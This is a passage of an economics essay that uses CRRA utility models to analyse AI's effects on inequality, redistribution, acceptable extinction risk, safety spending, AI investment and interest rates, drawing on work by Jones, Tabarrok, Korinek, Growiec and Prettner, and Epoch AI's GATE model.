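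Anthony Atkinson proposed a suitable measure in 1970. The equally distributed equivalent is the consumption level that, if everyone had it, would give the same total welfare as the actual unequal distribution. With CRRA utility and n people, it is

E = [(c_1^(1−γ) + … + c_n^(1−γ))/n]^(1/(1−γ)).

E is the geometric mean of everyone's consumption with log utility and the harmonic mean with γ = 2. For two people who consume 90 and 10, E is 30 with log utility and 18 with γ = 2. Here γ measures dislike of inequality, whereas elsewhere it measures dislike of risk, and a reader may reasonably want different values for the two.

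Suppose a tenth of the population owns all the capital, the other nine tenths earn all the wages, and everyone consumes their income. Average income without AI is normalized to 100. Workers get 60% of the total, or 66.7 each, and owners get 40%, or 400 each. In the extreme scenario, average income is 132.4. Workers get 45.2% of the total, or 66.5 each, and owners get the rest, or 725.6 each.

A representative household gains 32.4%. With log utility, the equivalent changes by a factor of

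(66.5/66.7)^0.9 × (725.6/400)^0.1 ≈ 0.998 × 1.061 ≈ 1.059,

which is a gain of about 5.9%. With γ = 2, it rises from

1/(0.9/66.7 + 0.1/400) ≈ 72.7 to 1/(0.9/66.5 + 0.1/725.6) ≈ 73.1,

or about 0.6%. Owners' incomes have risen by 81%, but with γ = 2 an extra dollar is worth so little to people that rich that it barely affects the result.

These numbers are sensitive to small changes in wages. Labour income is 0.3% below its no-AI level if calculated as GDP times the labour share, but 0.5% above it by the paper's own figure, which is the sum of the two groups' wage bills. With the paper's figure, the equivalent rises by 6.6% under log utility and 1.3% under γ = 2.

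Ownership matters much more. Suppose workers hold part of the capital in equal amounts, perhaps through pension funds, and the top tenth holds the rest:

| Share of capital that workers own | Rise in E, log utility | Rise in E, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| A quarter | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Half | 25.2% | 22.1% |

If workers own a quarter of the capital, a worker's income rises from 77.8 to 86.6, or about 11%. If everyone had the same wages and the same capital, everyone would gain 32.4%, exactly as the representative household does. The 26-point gap between that gain and the log-utility figure in the first row therefore results mostly from assuming that workers own no capital.

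The equivalent can also fall while GDP rises. Korinek and colleagues describe a case with the same technology as the substantial scenario, but more replacement of workers, no new tasks and a less flexible supply of capital. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, which would be a gain in a model with one household, but labour income falls by 4.3% of no-AI GDP. If a tenth of people own everything, the equivalent drops by about 4% with log utility and 7% with γ = 2.

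### Tabarrok's calculation

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks people worry too much about the labour share. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he argues that workers can earn as much as before from a smaller share of a much larger economy, because labour income is GDP multiplied by the labour share. If GDP is G times what it would have been without AI, the labour share can fall from 60% to 60%/G without reducing labour income.

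Suppose that without AI the economy would grow by 2% a year and labour would receive 60% of GDP. If AI raises growth to 5%, GDP after ten years is about 34% larger than it would have been, so the labour share can fall to about 45% before labour income drops below what it would have been without AI. If AI raises growth to 10%, GDP is more than twice as large, and the share can fall to 28%. If the share falls further, the transfer needed to restore labour income to its level without AI, as a fraction of GDP, is 60%/G minus the new share, where G is GDP with AI divided by GDP without it.

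Tabarrok calculates this transfer for three views of AI. A pessimist about AI's productivity expects growth of 2.1% and a labour share of 56.6%, which would require a transfer of 2.7% of GDP. An optimistic economist expects growth of 4.1% and a labour share of 51.4%, which would require no transfer. A technology optimist expects growth of 10% and a labour share of only 22.9%, which would require a transfer of 5.3% of GDP. That percentage looks small partly because GDP would have grown so much. Workers in this last case would earn 19% less than without AI, and the transfer would equal almost a quarter of their wages.

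The scenarios from Anthropic seem to support him. In the extreme one, G is 1.324, so labor's share can fall to 45.3% before workers as a whole lose, and it falls to 45.2%. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) extends the scenarios to ten years and finds that only the modest one then requires a transfer to workers as a whole.

His central point is correct, and it is a mistake to quote a falling labour share as proof that workers lose. But how well his point applies to the extreme scenario depends on the supply of capital. In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the cost of renting it. When Korinek and colleagues use 1% instead of 3%, GDP is 21.3% higher than without AI and the labour share is 41.2%, so labour income is about 17% lower and the transfer is over 8% of GDP. If capital is available in any amount at an unchanged return, labour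 income is about 17% higher. The near-perfect match in the main version is a coincidence that results from choosing 3%.

The ten-year extension is also doubtful. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model excludes physical work by robots. The workers who gain in the model are mostly those whose jobs AI software can't do, so their gains would be less secure in the 2030s if robots improved.

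### Workers are not one worker

Adding up all labour income treats all workers as one worker, much as a representative household treats all households as one. In the extreme scenario, the total wages of cognitive occupations are 31% lower than without AI. Wages are 11.5% lower, and there are 21.5% fewer jobs than in mid-2026. Total wages in the other occupations rise by nearly the same amount, so total labour income hardly changes, even though almost 18% of people from cognitive occupations are unemployed.

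We can extend the illustration to include unemployed people. Out of 1,000 people in the labour force, 962 have jobs without AI and 38 don't. In the extreme scenario, about 471 have cognitive jobs at 88.5% of the old wage, 410 have other jobs at 133.6% of it, and 119 are out of work. Suppose the owners fund benefits of 40% of the old wage for unemployed people in both cases. For workers alone, the equivalent falls by 1.3% with log utility and by 7.0% with γ = 2, although their total wages are almost unchanged.

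If we add the owners back as a tenth of the population, the equivalent for everyone rises by 4.7% with log utility and falls by 6.2% with γ = 2. The same scenario is therefore a 32.4% gain for the representative household but, with the common value γ = 2, a loss for the people it represents. The calculation uses incomes at a single moment. Incomes over a whole year would be more equal because people move in and out of work, and savings and a spouse's income would also help. On the other hand, the model gives everyone in an occupation group the same wage, and a laid-off manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns full electrician's pay. Some of the economists who reviewed the model told Anthropic that it can give only a coarse picture of the losses from displacement because it doesn't follow individual workers.

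A single figure for labour income also hides differences in how workers fare. In Jackson and Kanik's (2026) model, wages fall for labour that AI replaces, keep pace with GDP for labour that AI doesn't displace and that is used only to make final goods, and outgrow GDP for labour that is essential for building AI.

### What compensation would cost

Tabarrok accepts that steady labour income doesn't protect every worker, but thinks the remaining problem is manageable. Cognitive occupations earn 62.4% of wages, and wages are 60% of GDP without AI. A 31% loss in those occupations' wages therefore equals 11.6% of that GDP, or nearly 9% of the larger GDP in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues compare this loss to Social Security and Medicare combined. In the $44.4 trillion economy that Anthropic projects, it would be about $4 trillion a year.

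In the extreme scenario, the increase in GDP is almost three times what cognitive workers lose. Everyone else could make up that loss in full and still have a combined income about 50% higher than without AI, so the scenario easily passes Kaldor's test. But Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent, and that the regions of America that lost jobs to Chinese imports were mostly not compensated.

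One of Tabarrok's three replies is that occupations can shrink without layoffs. A retiring accountant doesn't have to retrain as a nurse, and a young person can choose nursing over accounting. He admits this won't help much by 2030, but it could help a lot over ten years.

He also suggests moving taxes from wages to consumption. If workers do 45% of the consuming, each dollar of tax moved saves them a dollar in wage tax and costs them 45 cents in consumption tax, so they gain 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5% of GDP would give them 2.75% of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) likewise conclude that consumption taxes become the main source of revenue as the labour share falls.

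However, as wages shrink, so do the taxes on them that could be cut. Federal payroll taxes are about 6% of GDP, or a tenth of wages if the labour share is 60%. For the technology optimist, with a labour share of 22.9%, they would raise only 2.3% of GDP at the same rate. Replacing all of them with a consumption tax would give workers about 1.8% of GDP, a third of the transfer they need. Cutting income taxes on wages could give them more. In the extreme scenario, the relief would also be badly targeted, since about 57% of wages would go to the occupations that had already gained. Unemployed people pay no payroll tax, and Tabarrok agrees that they would still need payments.

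His remaining reply is that governments have paid out large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, during a contraction, and Britain paid roughly 5% of GDP in compensation when it abolished slavery. These cases show that a state can pay quickly when it wants to, but both sums are well below 9%, neither was a permanent commitment, and the British money went to the slaveowners, who had far more political influence than the people they had enslaved.

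All of this assumes that AI brings rapid growth. Tabarrok himself says redistribution becomes very difficult if the labour share collapses while growth stays ordinary. In the case where GDP rises by only 7.2%, restoring the income of cognitive occupations would take 84% of the gain.

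## Weighing growth from AI against the risk of extinction

Some economists have used the CRRA household to ask how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. Charles Jones made the best-known attempt, and his answer depends heavily on γ. In his main example, a household with γ = 1 accepts about a 33% chance of extinction in exchange for decades of rapid growth, while a household with γ = 2 accepts about 4%.

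### When to stop using AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that society can run an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off. While the AI runs, everyone's consumption grows at rate g, and each year there is a probability δ that it kills everyone. To keep the problem simple, he lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume c = c_0e^(gT) every year from then on. Death has a utility of zero. With N people and a rate of impatience ρ, expected welfare is

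e^(−δT) × u(c_0e^(gT)) × N/ρ.

Running the AI slightly longer has a cost of δu(c), which is the extra chance of extinction times the utility people would lose. The benefit is g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times its marginal value. N and ρ multiply both, so they drop out. Society should continue until the cost equals the benefit, which happens when

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical American figure for a year of life is $250,000, which comes from valuing a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million and dividing by the 40 years they have left. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6 today.

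Jones uses CRRA utility plus a constant ū for the value of being alive, which gives

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

He sets today's average consumption to 1 and chooses ū so that v(1) = 6. For γ = 2, this means ū = 7. He then assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, a figure he admits is made up. Under these assumptions, the AI should run until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

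With log utility, 6 + log c = 10, so consumption must rise by a factor of e^4, or about 55. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, 7c − 1 = 10, so consumption must rise only by a factor of 11/7, or about 1.57.

| γ | Value of a year of life | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
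| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The log result is also sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. This is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is.

### Why infinite consumption adds so little

With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 at today's consumption (c = 1), 6.9 at ten times that, and always below 7. Utility has an upper bound whenever γ is above 1. Someone who already has six sevenths of the maximum utility would therefore lose far more by dying than they could gain by becoming richer.

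Jones uses a second model to find the largest risk of extinction that society should accept from AI. Growth now takes time, and the risk occurs only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The model discounts future utility by 2% a year, and half of that reflects mortality.

For γ = 2, a constant utility of 7 forever is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Under ordinary growth, utility is below 7 by 1/c each year. Growth shrinks this gap by 2% a year and discounting reduces its value by another 2%, so the total shortfall is 1/0.04 = 25, and life without AI is worth 325. If AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, life would be worth 350, so the household should accept an extinction risk of at most 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. If AI instead raised growth to 10%, the limit would be 4.9%.

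| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and the household would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and most readers will probably agree. That is a reason to distrust log utility at extreme levels of consumption, but it doesn't tell us where the upper bound is. The bound of 7 comes from one number measured at today's consumption and a formula that extrapolates from it to infinite consumption. Nobody has observed how people with fifty times today's average consumption would value a further increase if everyone around them were as rich and AI had invented new things to buy.

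### Longer lives

The acceptable risk of extinction is much higher if AI also cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The upper bound on utility applies to each year of life, so it doesn't limit the value of additional years. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and the lower mortality rate, the future is worth 7/0.015 = 467 instead of 350, and the acceptable risk rises from 7% to 30%. The reason Jones (2025) gives in a set of slides is that a person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters.

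Part of this gain comes from additional people. The model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster, and the planner counts everyone's utility. This matters most when the planner discounts the future very little. In one such case with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk is 3.1% if mortality stays the same and 91% if it halves. Jones also considers a world with a fixed number of births, no discounting and lives of a fixed length, where doubling that length would justify a risk of up to 50%.

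In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise their expected lifespan if the risk of universal death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success extended the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be about 33%.

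The average of 40 remaining years of life obscures as much disagreement between people as average consumption does. Suppose success meant that everyone had 60 years left to live. Someone who otherwise had 10 years left would gain expected years of life by accepting any risk below 83%, while a young person who expected 60 anyway would gain nothing. Bostrom's 97% also assumes that the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. He shows that discounting future years makes waiting more attractive.

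### Rich people and poor people

Jones notes that people's willingness to use AI would vary greatly with income. Poor people would take larger risks because they have more to gain from extra consumption. His formula for γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, shows how large the differences are if everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year while the AI runs.

Everyone wants to stop at the same level of consumption, 1.57 times today's average. A person who consumes half the average has to multiply their consumption by 1.57/0.5 = 3.14 to get there. This takes log(3.14)/0.1, or about 11.5 years, and carries a risk of 1 − e^(−0.115), or 11%. A person who consumes twice the average would refuse to start, because a year of life is already worth 13 years of consumption to them, which is above the threshold of 10.

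| Consumption today | Value of a year of life | Preferred years of use | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 0% |

Society has to choose a single length of time to run the AI, because nobody can opt out of extinction. If it follows the average person's preference and runs the AI for 4.5 years, expected utility rises by 9.5% for the poorer person and 1.4% for the average person, but falls by 1.7% for the richer person.

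A planner who adds up everyone's utility won't generally agree with the representative household either. Suppose half the population consumes 0.5 and the other half 1.5, so the average is still 1. With γ = 2, the equally distributed equivalent is 0.75. The planner runs the AI until this figure reaches 1.57, which takes 7.4 years and brings a 7% risk of extinction. If the two groups first shared their consumption equally, the same planner would stop after 4.5 years. The planner accepts more risk under inequality because growth is the only way to help poor people in this model, whereas redistribution would help them without risking anyone's life.

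### When the growth goes to owners

In these calculations, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and Jones does not consider unequal growth. If person i's consumption grows at rate g_i, that person wants the AI to keep running only while g_i is greater than δv(c_i). To accept a 1% yearly risk, someone with average consumption needs growth of at least 6% a year. A worker whose wages stay flat bears the same risk as everyone else but gains nothing, and so should refuse any risk, whether γ is 1 or 3.

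The owners of capital would also refuse to run the AI, even if they received all of the growth. In the earlier illustration, a tenth of the population owns all the capital, each owner consumes 4 times the average and each worker two thirds of it. Owners therefore have 40% of total consumption. If the total grows by 10% a year and all of the increase goes to them, their consumption grows by 25% a year at first. But with γ = 2, a year of an owner's life is worth 7 × 4 − 1 = 27 years of average owner consumption, so an owner needs growth of 27% to accept a 1% risk. As owners became richer, their consumption would grow more slowly and they would value their lives even more.

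The representative household in this economy would run the AI for 4.5 years, but no actual person would want to run it at all. Once there is a risk of death, a gain for the representative household no longer guarantees that even one real person gains, because the extra consumption goes to people whose utility is already close to its upper bound. With log utility, an owner would agree to run the AI because they would need growth of only 7.4%, but the workers would still refuse.

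*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) builds unequal gains into a model of stock prices. An AI "singularity" may raise total consumption by 50%. The household that represents ordinary investors then either doubles its share of the total, up to a limit of 100%, or loses half its share to the owners of private AI firms. In the numerical example, the household starts with 70% of total consumption, the good outcome has a 70% probability, and γ is 10. The household prefers to block AI, even if doing so permanently lowers its consumption by 1%. If it could buy stakes in the private firms, it would consume 50% more in either outcome and would let AI go ahead.

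AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen warns that the paper's proposition about blocking AI is correct only if there is no risk of extinction. The model gives extinction a utility of zero but leaves out the constant for the value of being alive, so extinction counts as an improvement.

Without extinction, the argument holds only if the household is sufficiently risk-averse. The bad outcome leaves it with 75% of its old consumption and the good one with 214%. Ignoring the cost of blocking AI, the household refuses these odds only if γ is above about 5, and would accept them with γ = 2. The risk of losing income is therefore a weaker reason for this household to stop AI than the example suggests, though it would be a much stronger reason for a household that gained nothing in the good outcome.

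### Three jobs for one number

In CRRA models, the same γ measures aversion to risk, to uneven consumption over time (its role in the Ramsey rule) and to inequality, though these aversions need not be equally strong. In Jones's first model, all the growth arrives at once and everyone is alike, so only the trade-off between more consumption and the risk of death matters. Timing matters in his second model, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of what AI delivers quickly. Inequality matters when a planner adds up the utilities of rich and poor people.

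Economists measure these attitudes in different ways and get different answers. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer 1.5. They cite studies by Hall, Chetty and Guvenen, but the estimates in those studies vary more widely than that. Hall found little sign that consumption growth responds to interest rates, which implies a very high γ. Chetty inferred from how wages affect working hours that γ is below 2 and probably near 1. Guvenen reconciled the two kinds of evidence with a model in which γ is about 1 for shareholders, who own most of the wealth, and about 10 for everyone else, who account for most of the consumption. If he is right, no single γ describes both investment and consumption. Mean risk aversion in the study of Swedish households was 7.57.

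With 10% growth and no change in mortality, Jones's second model gives an acceptable risk of 35% when γ is close to 1, about 10% when γ = 1.5, and 4.9% when γ = 2. If γ were 7.57, it would be about 0.25%. Reasonable people who use the same model but choose different values of γ can therefore disagree about the acceptable risk by a factor of more than 100.

Economists usually separate risk from timing with a utility function due to Epstein and Zin. It keeps γ for risk and adds a parameter ψ for timing, which measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. A household can then be cautious about gambles but willing to wait to consume. CRRA is the special case where ψ = 1/γ. Growiec and Prettner recommend Epstein-Zin utility for future work.

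Epstein–Zin preferences are hard to apply to extinction. A household with these preferences values an uncertain future as [E(V^(1−γ))]^(1/(1−γ)), where V is its lifetime utility from next year on and E means the average over possible outcomes. If V is zero in death and γ is above 1, V^(1−γ) is infinite in death, so the average is infinite and the whole expression is zero. Any chance of death, however small, would be as bad as certain death. To avoid this, the modeller has to give death a positive value, and the acceptable risk depends on the value chosen.

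A simpler way to separate the two is to keep Jones's utility function and add some aversion to gambles over whole lifetimes. Suppose γ is close to 1 and the household compares gambles by the average square root of lifetime utility. It still trades off consumption between years as before, but the risk it accepts for 10% growth falls from 35% to 1 − √0.65, or about 19%.

### A representative individual who refuses almost any risk

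In a paper first circulated in 2025, Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept and how much of its consumption a "representative individual" would give up to avoid that risk. With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% annual growth under AI, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would go ahead with AI only if extinction came at least 196 years later.

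These limits are so low mainly because the model's assumptions make life so valuable relative to consumption. Utility is zero when consumption equals 1, which the paper describes as the subsistence level. Its results for log utility imply that consumption today is about 47,000, as if people could subsist on one dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If today's consumption were 16 times subsistence instead, a year of life would be worth 6 years of consumption, and the acceptable risk would be about 16% rather than 0.28%. So the paper's result does not show that a planner with ordinary preferences would reject almost any risk.

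The paper's finding about willingness to pay is more robust. With log utility, the representative individual would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Setting the value of a year of life to 6 reduces this only to about 80%. The share is so large partly because the individual expects the economy to grow by 30% a year, so even a fifth of consumption would soon exceed what people have today.

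### Paying for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At either level of risk, the household with log utility in his earlier model would accept the risk in exchange for 10% growth, but the household with γ = 2 would refuse unless AI also reduced mortality.

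The basic calculation needs no growth model. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones has a representative household divide its income between consumption and safety until the last dollar is worth the same in both uses. If s is the share of income it spends on safety, this implies

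s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

His baseline assumes that spending is more effective. AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, spending could eliminate up to half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be eliminated. The household, which places no value on future generations, then spends 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If it cared about one future generation as large as the present one, it would spend 29.5%.

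Nobody knows how effective spending to reduce the extinction risk from AI would be, so Jones repeats the calculation 10 million times with different values for the risk, its response to spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two thirds of cases and zero in a third, typically where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. If the risk were 0.1% and the other values stayed at their baseline, no spending would be justified.

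Jones assumes γ = 2 here, but the result is much less sensitive to γ than the acceptable risk in his earlier paper. In the baseline, spending would be about 18% of GDP with log utility and 14% with γ = 3. He takes the value of life from data, so γ determines only how much utility people lose by giving up some of today's consumption, and he doesn't have to guess how they would feel if they were 55 times richer. A representative household is more reliable when the modeller uses it close to the conditions in which economists measured its preferences.

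Unequal gains also do less damage to the argument for safety spending, because a worker who receives none of the growth still has a life to protect. But the amount people would pay for safety varies widely with their consumption. With γ = 2, if a life is worth $10 million to someone with average consumption, the same formula gives about $2 million for someone with half as much and $43 million for someone with twice as much. A tax of 15.8% of everyone's income would therefore take more from poor people than safety is worth to them, even though it matched what the representative household would choose.

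### One death and everyone's death

A model with a representative household cannot distinguish between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that each person has a 10% chance of dying either way, so his planner treats the two as equivalent. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify stricter limits on risk.

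In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but children offer no protection against extinction. Extinction risk therefore always adds to the rate at which people discount the future. Perversely, a greater threat makes people more impatient, so they want to invest less in preventing it.

The acceptable risk also depends on how the planner values population size. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that AI delivers infinite consumption and doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. A planner who values each additional person equally would accept up to a 52% risk of extinction. If additional people count for less as the population grows, the limit falls to 36% in one version and 8% in another. The choice among these weightings doesn't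 depend on how anyone values their own consumption, so estimates of γ can't settle it.

In reality, a few companies and governments may decide how fast to develop AI. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the people who run them may be unusually willing to take existential risks, and they represent this willingness roughly with a γ of 1 or less. Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". Competition could lead them to take existential risks even if they are very risk averse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A representative household that chooses for everyone has no rivals, so its preferred level of risk is weak evidence of the level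 such a race would produce.

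## Saving, AI investment and interest rates

A society that accepts the risks of advanced AI must still decide how much to spend on building it. Spending on chips and data centres leaves less output to consume now, so the decision depends on how a household weighs consumption now against later. The same preferences link growth to interest rates, and some economists have used that link to judge whether investors expect AI to transform the economy soon.

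### A planner who invests for everyone

*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, models this investment decision for the whole world. A social planner divides output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also divides computing power between training new AI systems and running them.

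The planner maximises the utility of a representative household:

∫ e^(−(ρ−n)t) × [c(t)^(1−γ) − 1]/(1−γ) dt.

This is CRRA utility added up continuously over an infinite future. Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth, which the formula subtracts from impatience, ρ, because more people's utility counts as the population grows. By default γ is 1.45, ρ is 5% a year and n is 0.25%.

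In *GATE*, training with more computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and the planner can invest part of the extra output in more computing power. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. For AI to do all of them, the largest training run must grow from 5 × 10^25 operations to about 3 × 10^36, counting better software as extra hardware. The process is slowed by tasks that still need people, which hold back output, and by the cost of adding hardware, which rises steeply if the planner adds it quickly.

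Epoch AI reports that in its model, the planner's investment in computing may exceed 10% of world GDP, about fifty times the level when the model came out. Growth during automation is between 6% and 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times the usual 3%. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and attributes it partly to the assumption that AI software can replace workers without robots or other equipment. In its guide for users, Epoch AI says that the model's outputs are not its forecasts and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers.

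Actual spending is far lower but has grown quickly. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. The 2026 figure would be about 0.7% of world GDP, and GATE's planner would start by spending about 26 times as much. The comparison is rough because the figure leaves out other firms and countries and includes some spending unrelated to AI.

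This gap doesn't show that the world invests too little. The planner knows that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, but the five firms don't. Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms risk bankruptcy if expected profits don't grow in line with their spending. The planner also counts all the benefits of research, including those that a firm would lose to its competitors. GATE has an optional setting to account for this. At its default value, the planner acts as though only an eighth of its research spending had any effect. Another setting makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. Both settings reduce investment.

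### Which results depend on the household

Whether AI can eventually do every task is an assumption about technology and doesn't depend on γ. But how much consumption the planner gives up to reach that point depends heavily on the household's preferences. Suppose consumption per person will be ten times higher in 15 years. If ρ is 5%, a dollar invested today must return about $21 by then to be worth the sacrifice when γ = 1, about $60 when γ = 1.45, and about $2,100 when γ = 3.

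The household also affects growth after full automation. GATE then behaves roughly like an economy whose output is proportional to its capital, so the return on investment no longer falls as capital accumulates. Under the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/γ. If technology fixed the return at 40%, consumption would grow by 35% a year with γ = 1, by 24% with γ = 1.45 and by 12% with γ = 3. Explosive growth in such a model therefore requires a household willing to keep reinvesting most of its income.

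There is little evidence for the values of the two preference parameters. The *GATE* paper bases γ mainly on a meta-analysis of how willing people are to shift consumption between years. The American average implies a γ of about 1.7, but the paper chooses a lower value because people in richer countries seem more willing to do this. However, the paper calls γ relative risk aversion, and its setting for uncertainty uses the same number for the planner's caution about gambles.

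A more serious problem is that the paper bases its 5% for impatience on the rates at which governments discount future consumption, usually 3% to 7%, but the formula needs a rate for discounting utility. A government's rate normally includes an allowance for people becoming richer, the γg term in the Ramsey rule. If growth is 2% and γ is 1.45, that allowance is 2.9 percentage points, so a government rate of 5% leaves only 2.1% for impatience. GATE's formula already includes the allowance through γ, so using the full 5% counts it twice. With 2.1%, the planner would invest even more.

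Treating everyone as one household matters most for displaced workers. In one optional version of GATE, workers whose tasks AI takes over leave the labour force permanently, but the model's budget still gives every member of the workforce the same consumption c, so a worker who loses a job bears only a share of the lost output. The paper acknowledges that the model has no wages, prices or interest rates and no differences in preferences. If everyone had the same γ and ρ and full insurance, none of this would affect total investment. Without insurance, workers who feared displacement would probably save more than the planner does on their behalf.

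Epoch AI also published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who praises the model's treatment of hardware and software. He notes that the planner's solution would match the market outcome if markets were sufficiently complete, apart from the effects of research on people who don't pay for it. He would like to see how taxes and subsidies change the results. He doubts that firms necessarily do too little AI research, because they don't bear all the risks they create and may overinvest when they expect one winner to take most of the market. He also objects to using a single constant for how much people and machines complement each other, since this will probably change as AI improves. That criticism is about technology, so it would apply however many households the model had.

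Assuming a single household even limits what technology the model can include. GATE leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, although many economists consider this effect the most important route to faster growth. One reason the paper gives is that including it could make growth accelerate until consumption became infinite, which is hard to handle when a planner maximises one household's utility over all future time.

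### Interest rates as a forecast

The planner's preferences in GATE imply an interest rate, though the paper doesn't report one. With ρ at 5%, γ at 1.45 and consumption growing by 30% a year, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 48.5%. If investors expected growth like that and behaved like the planner, long-term interest rates would be far above current market rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this argument for both good and bad outcomes. If people expect to be much richer, the Ramsey rule implies a much higher interest rate. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% takes the interest rate from 5% to 61%. Extinction risk also raises the rate, because it adds to impatience. If the risk is δ a year, the rule becomes

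r = ρ + δ + γg.

The important interest rates are real rates, which are adjusted for inflation. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or financial markets are badly underestimating how soon it will arrive.

The inference needs several premises besides the Ramsey rule. Enough investors must have considered the possibility and be willing to trade on it. Trading on extinction is harder than it sounds, because someone who borrows heavily and turns out to be wrong still has to repay. The people whose trades set bond prices must expect a share of the growth, and uncertainty must not make them save so much that it cancels the effect. Extra consumption must also lose value as quickly as γ implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise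 interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if AI invents goods that people will badly want, an extra dollar in 2050 could be worth more than the formula assumes, which would give people a reason to save.

Even if every premise holds, low rates are only weak evidence against a modest chance of transformative AI. Suppose the rate without AI is 5%, so a bond that pays $1 in 30 years costs about 23 cents. Investors then come to see a 10% chance that within ten years AI will either start growth of 30% a year or kill everyone. In both cases the dollar in year 30 is worth almost nothing to them, so the bond's price falls by a tenth, to about 21 cents. Its yield rises from 5% to only 5.4%, compared with about 7.5% if the chance were 50% and 13.4% if it were 90%. Low yields can therefore rule out that investors are confident in short timelines, but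 a 10% chance would be hard to detect among the other things that move bond prices.

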